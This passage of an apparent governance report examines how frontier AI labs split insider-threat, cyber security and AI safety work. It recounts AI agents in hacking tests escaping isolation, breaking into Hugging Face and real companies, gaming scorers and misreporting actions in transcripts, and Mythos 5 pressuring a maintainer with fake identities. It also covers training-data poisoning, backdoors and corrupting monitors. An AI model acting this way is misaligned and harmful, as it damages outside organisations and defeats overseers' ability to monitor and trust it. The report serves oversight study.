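A jury convicted Ding, but Alfozan has not yet been tried. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, both men were in touch with a possible future employer abroad while they still worked for an American company. Requiring employees to declare outside work and job offers would give personnel staff a chance to learn of such contacts. A determined thief would ignore the rules, but undeclared work is much easier to prove than espionage and gives the company grounds to act early.

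### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Cases like these may tempt a lab to treat nationality as a warning sign, and there is some reason to do so, because a government can threaten or reward an employee's relatives who live in its territory. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for the tickets that Alfozan's wife and baby used to leave the United States the day after Alfozan's arrest.

Nationality is still a poor way to identify thieves. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with helping Saudi Arabia obtain private information about users (US Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). A jury later convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, who was a US citizen. The other, a Saudi, had left the country before prosecutors charged him, and prosecutors cited his departure when they argued for keeping Alfozan in custody.

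Labs depend on researchers from abroad, almost all of whom will never steal anything. If those researchers feel their employer distrusts them, some will leave, and others may hide an approach from a foreign official for fear that the company would blame them. A lab needs employees to report such approaches early, since it has few other ways of learning about them. Basing extra checks on what a job gives access to, and applying them to everyone in that job, is safer than basing them on nationality.

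Leopold Aschenbrenner's account suggests that Chinese infiltration was a sensitive subject inside OpenAI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that after he shared a 2023 memo about it with board members, the personnel department gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

### Leaks and safety warnings

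OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He told Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

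An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. He and the company agree that he raised concerns and then lost his job, but disagree about whether one caused the other. Outsiders would find it hard to judge, since an employer can have a real complaint about a leak and still punish it more severely because the employee has been a nuisance.

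A similar dispute broke out in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of leaking information about model architectures to an outside safety researcher. Its security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Security officers saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Around the same time, other OpenAI staff found the recorder behind the television.

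OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

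The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Their letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI architectures that would be harder to monitor. They said they had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

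The public evidence does not settle who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people use them for privacy. Unpublished architectures are among a lab's most valuable secrets, so OpenAI had good reason to investigate. It may also be unable to explain the breach fully without revealing more of its secrets. But the researchers had been warning colleagues about these architectures, which they thought could make models more capable and harder to understand or control. An outside expert could hardly assess that warning without learning something about the designs.

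Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking up. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to stop talking to outside safety organisations. At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

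California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who wants a second opinion from METR depends largely on the company's permission.

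Labs could make clearer what employees may tell evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with METR lists the categories of information that employees must hold back, so staff can check the list before they speak. Evaluators may still not learn about a dangerous design, because architectures are one of the categories. OpenAI has also tried bringing evaluators inside, in a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings that it could share.

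## Where AI safety and cyber security overlap and conflict

AI agents now do much of the work inside labs, using logins and permissions like those of employees. A lab therefore has to plan for a misbehaving model as well as a disloyal engineer. AI safety staff know the most about how models misbehave, while cyber security staff control which systems and data a model can access.

### How each team depends on the other

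AI safety depends on cyber security because a stolen model runs without the lab's filters, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Cyber security depends on AI safety because a model that misbehaves inside the lab can get through the lab's defences. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in its tests gained administrator control of part of the company's research computing on 19 July 2026. They also got access to login tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Some of the agents used keys that agents in earlier tests had left behind.

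Models inside a lab can be more dangerous than the ones customers use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs use their newest models for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models may also have access to weights, training systems and security controls.

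Delaney and colleagues assess this danger by means, motive and opportunity. Tests of a model's hacking skill provide evidence of means, tests for cheating and deception provide evidence of motive, and the model's permissions determine its opportunity. AI safety staff hold most of the evidence about means and motive, while cyber security staff hold most of the evidence about opportunity. Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, which either team would struggle to do without the other's records. The same approach works for human insiders, who can do more damage with an unfiltered model's help.

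A model could also sabotage the safety research it is supposed to help with. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help. Those two models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for their successors.

### Tampering with a model during training

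An intruder may want to change a model rather than steal its weights. A corrupted model could write insecure code for every customer, or it could contain a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until it reads a phrase the attacker has chosen. Caps on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the attacker only has to get a small amount of data in, and labs take in huge quantities of outside data for training. In October 2025, research by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than people had believed.

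Delaney and colleagues list many places an attacker could target, including training text written by other models, the code that runs the training, the tests, and the AI graders that mark a model's answers. The list also includes the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks successfully. An attacker could also corrupt the model that monitors a more powerful one, which would leave the powerful model unchanged but prevent the lab from seeing what it was doing.

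If an attacker breaks in and tampers with a lab's training data, security staff can find the intrusion. Their logs may show that someone changed a dataset without permission, and which training runs used it, but not whether the change affected the model's behaviour. Safety staff can test for that, though they may miss a backdoor unless they happen to try the phrase that triggers it. With a list of the altered files, they would know what to look for. Security staff could likewise use odd behaviour in a new model to work out which files to check. If the attacker instead planted the data on the public web, there may be no intrusion to find, and the lab has to rely on filtering its data and testing the model.

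Accidental faults in training suggest how hard it would be to spot deliberate ones. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had caused this. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, so a saboteur's task would have been one flawed task among many. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

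Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic was studying the effects of accidents, but an attacker who slipped such tasks into a training run might get a similar result. The attacker would probably need more than a few, because the sound tasks in a normal run would dilute their effect.

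### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI turns off some safeguards when it tests models' hacking skills, so it relies on isolation to keep the tests safe. The isolation failed in the summer of 2026, when agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to many tests at once and used the service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, accessed several computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

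The agents were supposed to work alone, but they used the shared service as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their investigation did not cover the company's handling of the incident.

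Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI thought the agents were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Either way they were cheating, and OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

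OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a hacking test, and they correctly concluded that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the service crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it with some of the flaws fixed and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

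Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the agents' activity in its own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in on 20 July.

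The incident fell within both teams' remits, and the 27 June decision needed knowledge from both. A security responder can see suspicious network activity during a hacking test as the test working as intended. Someone who studies alignment might have worried more that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. OpenAI acknowledged that its incident response leaders did not recognise in early July how significant the messages were, though other staff had seen them weeks before.

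### Anthropic's models and three organisations

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The testing company Irregular had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the machines had internet access, although Claude had been told they did not. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

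Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had usually reasoned that the systems were part of the exercise. It changed its view after further experiments, published in September. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original test and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without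 the rest of the record were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

Changing the diagnosis from operational failure to misalignment affects who has to act. After an operational failure, a lab improves its test environments and supplier checks. If the model is misaligned, the lab also has to change how it trains the model, because the model may do something similar wherever it finds another gap.

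Responsibility for the open connection was harder to assign because the environment belonged to a supplier. Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April, but it admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of the records after the evaluations. The July search also missed some records. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. It found no other incidents of similar severity.

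### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

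The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI took much longer, but it had tens of thousands of agents to track.

Nobody had set up monitoring to watch UK AISI's test while it ran, so general security monitoring caught the problem instead. Allowing internet access was a decision about the test's design, and UK AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the institute followed up on security and alignment separately.

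The alignment work uncovered a problem that containment would not have fixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the incident, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

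Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Google and China's Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents.

### What security costs safety research

Safety testing was among the first things to slow when the labs tightened their controls. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. OpenAI disabled the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and did not automatically restart less risky ones. During such pauses, labs know less about what their newest models can do.

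Anthropic now asks outside testers who run hacking tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default. Testers are also asked to check the isolation before each test, make sure the tasks are solvable and monitor the runs continuously. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access, which may turn out to be false. The rules are sensible, but a small organisation will find them harder to follow than a lab would. A model tested without internet access may also seem less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

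Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It has not been established whether this was connected to the summer's incidents.

Some people in AI safety expect security to have much greater drawbacks if labs ever become secure enough to withstand the most capable states. They think safety research would suffer more than capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Many safety researchers experiment on the strongest model available, for example by testing training methods, attacking the monitors around it or studying its internal activity. Under strict security, they might wait days for permission to run an experiment. They might also be unable to take the results away, since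 detailed data on a model's internal activity could reveal information about its weights. They would have fewer colleagues to consult and could not freely use the newest model as an assistant.

Most of these restrictions would also slow capabilities researchers, who need access to model weights, large amounts of outside data and other teams' results. Safety research would suffer more only if it depended more on wide access. That is probably true of testing by outsiders, whom a secure site would exclude first, and of research on models' internal activity. The case is weaker for alignment training, which often takes place in the same training runs as capabilities work.

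Anthropic's security drive in 2026 is a partial test of the argument. From early April, security took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, so the drive shifted staff from products and capabilities to safety and security. The freeze on training tasks probably slowed capabilities work as well. Safety research lost some access when Anthropic paused its hacking tests. OpenAI's restrictions also affected both capabilities and safety, as the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

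These measures lasted weeks or months and fell well short of the security needed to stop a state attacker, and neither company has published how much research it lost. They don't show that safety research suffers most of the loss, but permanent measures could have a different effect. Much would depend on whether managers give safety researchers computing time inside the secure area and answer their requests promptly. If managers give priority to requests from the teams closest to a product launch, safety research could well suffer more than other work.

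Weak security also takes time away from safety research. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its researchers would then not have had to spend the late summer reconstructing what Claude had done.

### Disclosure and secrecy

Safety staff have good reason to want incidents published, because other labs can then look for the same fault. Anthropic found its three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement. Security staff have to consider what an attacker could learn from the same details. On 6 July, OpenAI privately told the maker of the shared service about a flaw so that it could fix it. Anthropic said it would release a lightly redacted record of Mythos 5's run but held back the other records to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

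Outside investigators face similar limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report except the general scope and terms of their work. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators, so METR can learn more than it can publish.

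The two aims do not always conflict. METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers can put some trust in that judgement because METR does not work for Anthropic, but they cannot check it themselves.

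Delaney and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of the risks from AI misbehaviour, but giving regulators the details of insider-threat defences in confidence, since a malicious employee could use those details as a guide. These two kinds of information will be harder to separate when the insider is a model, because a detailed account of how a lab catches misbehaving agents could help later models avoid detection if it ended up in their training data.

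Incident reports published quickly can also contain mistakes. Anthropic announced its incidents a week after it began looking for them. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and that wanting to disclose promptly had limited its analysis. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. On that schedule, developers can reliably identify which systems an agent entered in a first report, but they may be wrong about why it entered them.

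### Joint teams, shared response and separate command

Safety and security staff rely on the same records of what agents do, and some agents have learned to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented some of the agent's actions, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though it may have examined different records. Accurate records can also mislead. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR argued in October that labs should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure. This would require cyber security staff to protect records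 that safety staff know how to interpret.

A lab could put alignment researchers and security engineers in a joint team under the same manager. They would learn from each other, and nobody would have to argue about which department should deal with an agent that cheats by hacking. But the people who want a test's results would share a manager with the people who might have to stop the test. Anthropic's temporary transfers brought some of the benefits of a joint team without permanently merging the departments.

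Separate chains of command make it easier for security staff to stop a test that safety staff want to finish, and easier for a warning to get lost. A warning may have been lost this way at OpenAI between May and July, though the company has not said whether its reporting lines were the cause.

OpenAI has since chosen to share incident response among its safety, security and research staff. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour and can lead to the experiment being stopped. If safety, security and research staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have paged the security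 team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had expanded that monitoring after studying the attack.

The British institute's response also suggests that sharing works. Its security staff noticed the traffic, and the people running the test quickly found out what the agent was doing. Two organisations are not much evidence, but the warnings at OpenAI went unheeded mainly because the people who saw them did not understand them. Bringing in other specialists directly addresses that problem. Sharing also lets security staff keep reporting to a manager who does not need the test's results. The arrangement will be harder to sustain if false alarms are common, because each pause delays researchers, who will then press for a looser rule.

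## Who settles disputes between the teams

Sharing incident response works as long as the teams agree. Suppose safety researchers want another week to test a model's hacking skills, while the cyber security team thinks the network around the test is too weak. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets when staff pause, but somebody still has to decide when the test may resume. OpenAI and Anthropic have published procedures for deciding whether to release a model. They have published much less about disagreements over a test, access to weights or an employee under suspicion. Such disagreements presumably go up the management chain to someone in charge of both teams.

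### Reporting lines

Anthropic's security department, which includes the physical security team, is part of the engineering organisation under Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer. Patil reports to Daniela Amodei, the president, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The department could therefore settle a dispute between cyber and physical security itself. A dispute between security staff and alignment researchers would probably go to Daniela Amodei or her brother Dario, the chief executive. It is unclear whether Vitaly Gudanets, the CISO, and the head of physical security report directly to Patil.

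A weakness of this arrangement is that the executive whose engineers build Anthropic's products also has authority over the people who may need to delay those products. But the arrangement also makes it easier to move engineers into security, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

At OpenAI, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese through Saachi Jain. It is unclear whom the CISO, Dane Stuckey, and the head of corporate security report to. Since Security and Corporate Security are separate departments, a dispute between them may have to go as high as Sam Altman, who now has fewer senior colleagues to settle it for him. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, has left and that Fidji Simo, once regarded as Altman's second-in-command, is now a part-time adviser. Some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

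### A disputed release at OpenAI

The process for deciding a disputed release is clearer. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. If an executive overrules the advisory group, the committee can therefore examine the written reasoning later.

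Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, when Sam Altman left it. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee can therefore stop a launch that Altman wants, but it is not established whether it has ever done so.

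The committee can only settle disputes that are brought to it, and the advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, who may hesitate to take a disagreement with their own executives to the committee. OpenAI did not name the group's members in the 2025 framework. Sandhini Agarwal, who led the group that year, has since left, and it is unclear who succeeded her. Astra's release doesn't show how well this route works when the group and the executives disagree, because the executives approved the release after the group had made its recommendation.

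OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cyber security incidents, and an intrusion by one of its own models could fall under both. Staff could therefore disagree about which plan applies before they decide what to do. OpenAI has decided to share incident response among safety, security and research staff, which should make this less likely.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

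At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide on any plans that depend on it to release or develop models. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, they then send their decision, the report and colleagues' criticisms of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board's membership. The directors and trustees therefore see the criticisms only after the decision. The approval procedure does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

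The officer also interprets the policy, makes sure it has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. Staff can report anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a summary of all these reports every quarter. At least 200 employees see the Risk Reports in full, which means many people could criticise a decision based on a weak report.

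The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and defends going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. This is a real check on an argument that Anthropic might otherwise use to excuse almost any release. But the chief executive and the officer, who approve the reports, could avoid the stricter procedure by playing down how much their case depends on that argument.

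Anthropic also announced an executive risk council in spring 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles. The governance rules in the July 2026 policy do not mention it. The council may still meet, but its members and powers are unclear.

According to Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so. Electing new directors could change the company's direction, but it is too slow to settle a dispute about next week's release. The trust can act sooner by demanding an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

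Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both come from outside Anthropic's management. This matters because Daniela Amodei chairs the full board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, so she would preside if Patil's department lost an argument with her and appealed to the board. She also sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq's rules don't require to be independent because the trust controls most of the board seats.

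The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's membership partly supports the latter view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists an economist, a national security expert and a physicist as trustees. They may be good judges of whether executives are behaving responsibly, but they would need advice on whether executives are interpreting a model's test results correctly.

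### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk work into three lines of defence. The people who run an activity manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk or compliance set the rules and challenge how the first group applies them. Internal auditors, who answer to the board, check both. The separation matters because people who want a project to succeed tend to underestimate its dangers, and specialists who helped design its protections are poor judges of whether those protections work.

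Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a map of its teams on this model, so the table is an inference from their published duties.

| Function | Runs the work and its controls | Oversees the risk | Checks independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Researchers, capability testers, safeguards engineers | Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI; Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic | Yearly outside review of procedures at Anthropic; not established at OpenAI |
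| Cyber security | Engineers who manage networks, access and code | The CISO | Outside auditors who certify security controls |
| Corporate security | Guards, operations rooms, executive protection | The head of corporate security | Not established |

The labs' safety teams build the safeguards, test them and help write the reports on whether they are good enough. At Anthropic, this overlap between building and checking has also reached senior management. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, and in November 2025 Observer described him as overseeing the development of the company's main models. If he still does both jobs, one of the two people who approve a model also helps to build it.

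Work can be missed when several teams share responsibility for it, as in hacking tests. Safety staff choose the tasks, security staff guard the network, and a supplier may build the test environment. Each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked whether the model can reach the internet. Anthropic overlooked such tests in its security drive, and OpenAI's responders let one continue after they found agents moving through the network. A risk officer responsible for the whole test would have been more likely to ask whether it was safe to run.

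Investigations of employees leave another gap. While investigating a leak, OpenAI's security team examined the phones of three safety researchers who had criticised the company's plans and whose job included finding fault with it. The company may have been right about the leak, but staff would have more reason to believe so if someone outside management had reviewed the evidence. An audit department could do that without publishing the secrets involved.

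### Internal audit and secrecy

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for such a department. Labs already pay outsiders to test particular models and certify their security controls. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checks the organisation as a whole, for example whether staff follow the safety framework or whether a warning reaches the people who can act on it. Internal auditors, which most listed companies already have, report directly to the board, so a manager cannot easily suppress their findings.

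Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Audits of systems cover things that change more slowly, like access controls, logs and the protection of weights. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

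The main difficulty is secrecy. Auditors who can read code, logs and test results can check managers' claims for themselves, but a foreign intelligence service might want to recruit them. If they see only policies and organisation charts, they are less of a security risk but may miss a control that exists only on paper. Gomez and colleagues propose giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in closed rooms, and limiting how much sensitive material they can see and for how long.

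One proposal is a mixed audit team, run by an employee who brings in outside specialists. The employee can handle the most secret material, and the outsiders have less to lose by criticising the company. The team's independence would still be hard to protect in a young company run by its founders. Major models also come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss several.

A lab could start with the audits that require the least access to secrets. An auditor needs minutes and memos to find out how often executives reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but doesn't need model weights. Such an audit would probably not have found the flaws that let OpenAI's agents onto the internet, because finding them would have required access to the test systems.

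Anthropic has adopted part of the idea by commissioning a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not judge whether its decisions were good, so the company could pass even if it released a dangerous model, as long as it followed those procedures.

### Outside scores and their limits

Governance is the area where labs could improve most by copying each other, according to the grades that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve safety frameworks in 2025. The median company scored 20% for governance, while a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%, the widest gap of the four areas graded. Perhaps this is because other industries have long known how to run a risk committee, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of AI.

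Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Many frameworks did not make clear who had final authority or could veto a decision, and often used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Such vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

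The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers more than the frameworks, using 33 indicators in six areas. No company scored above a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The institute's campaigning may influence its choice of indicators, but Stelling and colleagues, who adapted theirs from older industries, also scored the companies well below the maximum.

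Stelling and colleagues checked whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the company carried it out well. A lab could therefore raise its score by copying a competitor's best paragraphs without changing its practices, while a careful lab that publishes little would score badly. Outsiders would need records and interviews to learn how often executives overrule safety staff, or whether a worried engineer knows whom to call at night, because even a good framework does not show this.

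### What the law requires

California and the European Union already require labs to explain some of this, and New York will from 2027. None of them requires a lab to have a CISO, a risk officer or a particular chain of command.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance and how they protect unreleased model weights. It also requires them to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to update directors on those reports every quarter. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalise what many labs already did.

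The law did prompt companies to write new documents. Anthropic published its plan in December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers the risk of models helping with cyber attacks, for which Anthropic's own policy has no threshold. OpenAI's legal document covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework addresses deaths in the thousands.

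A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone will do little to deter it, but a public finding that it had broken its framework might. Companies also have a perverse incentive to make vaguer promises, because it is harder to catch them breaking those.

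New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law, but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident. A lab that operates in both states will need its safety and security staff to agree within 72 hours on what happened.

The European Union's rules go furthest on internal organisation. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it for those models since 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter requires them to decide who owns each major risk, who monitors it, who oversees it and who assures the board that the whole process works. This division of roles is close to the three lines of defence. Gomez and colleagues think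 an internal audit department could provide the assurance to the board, though the code leaves that choice to the company. The chapter also requires companies to name the attackers, including insiders, that their security should withstand.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance with the Act in some other way. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. The limit for Anthropic, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, would be about $138 million, and it will rise steeply with the company's sales.

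### RAND's models for enforcing security

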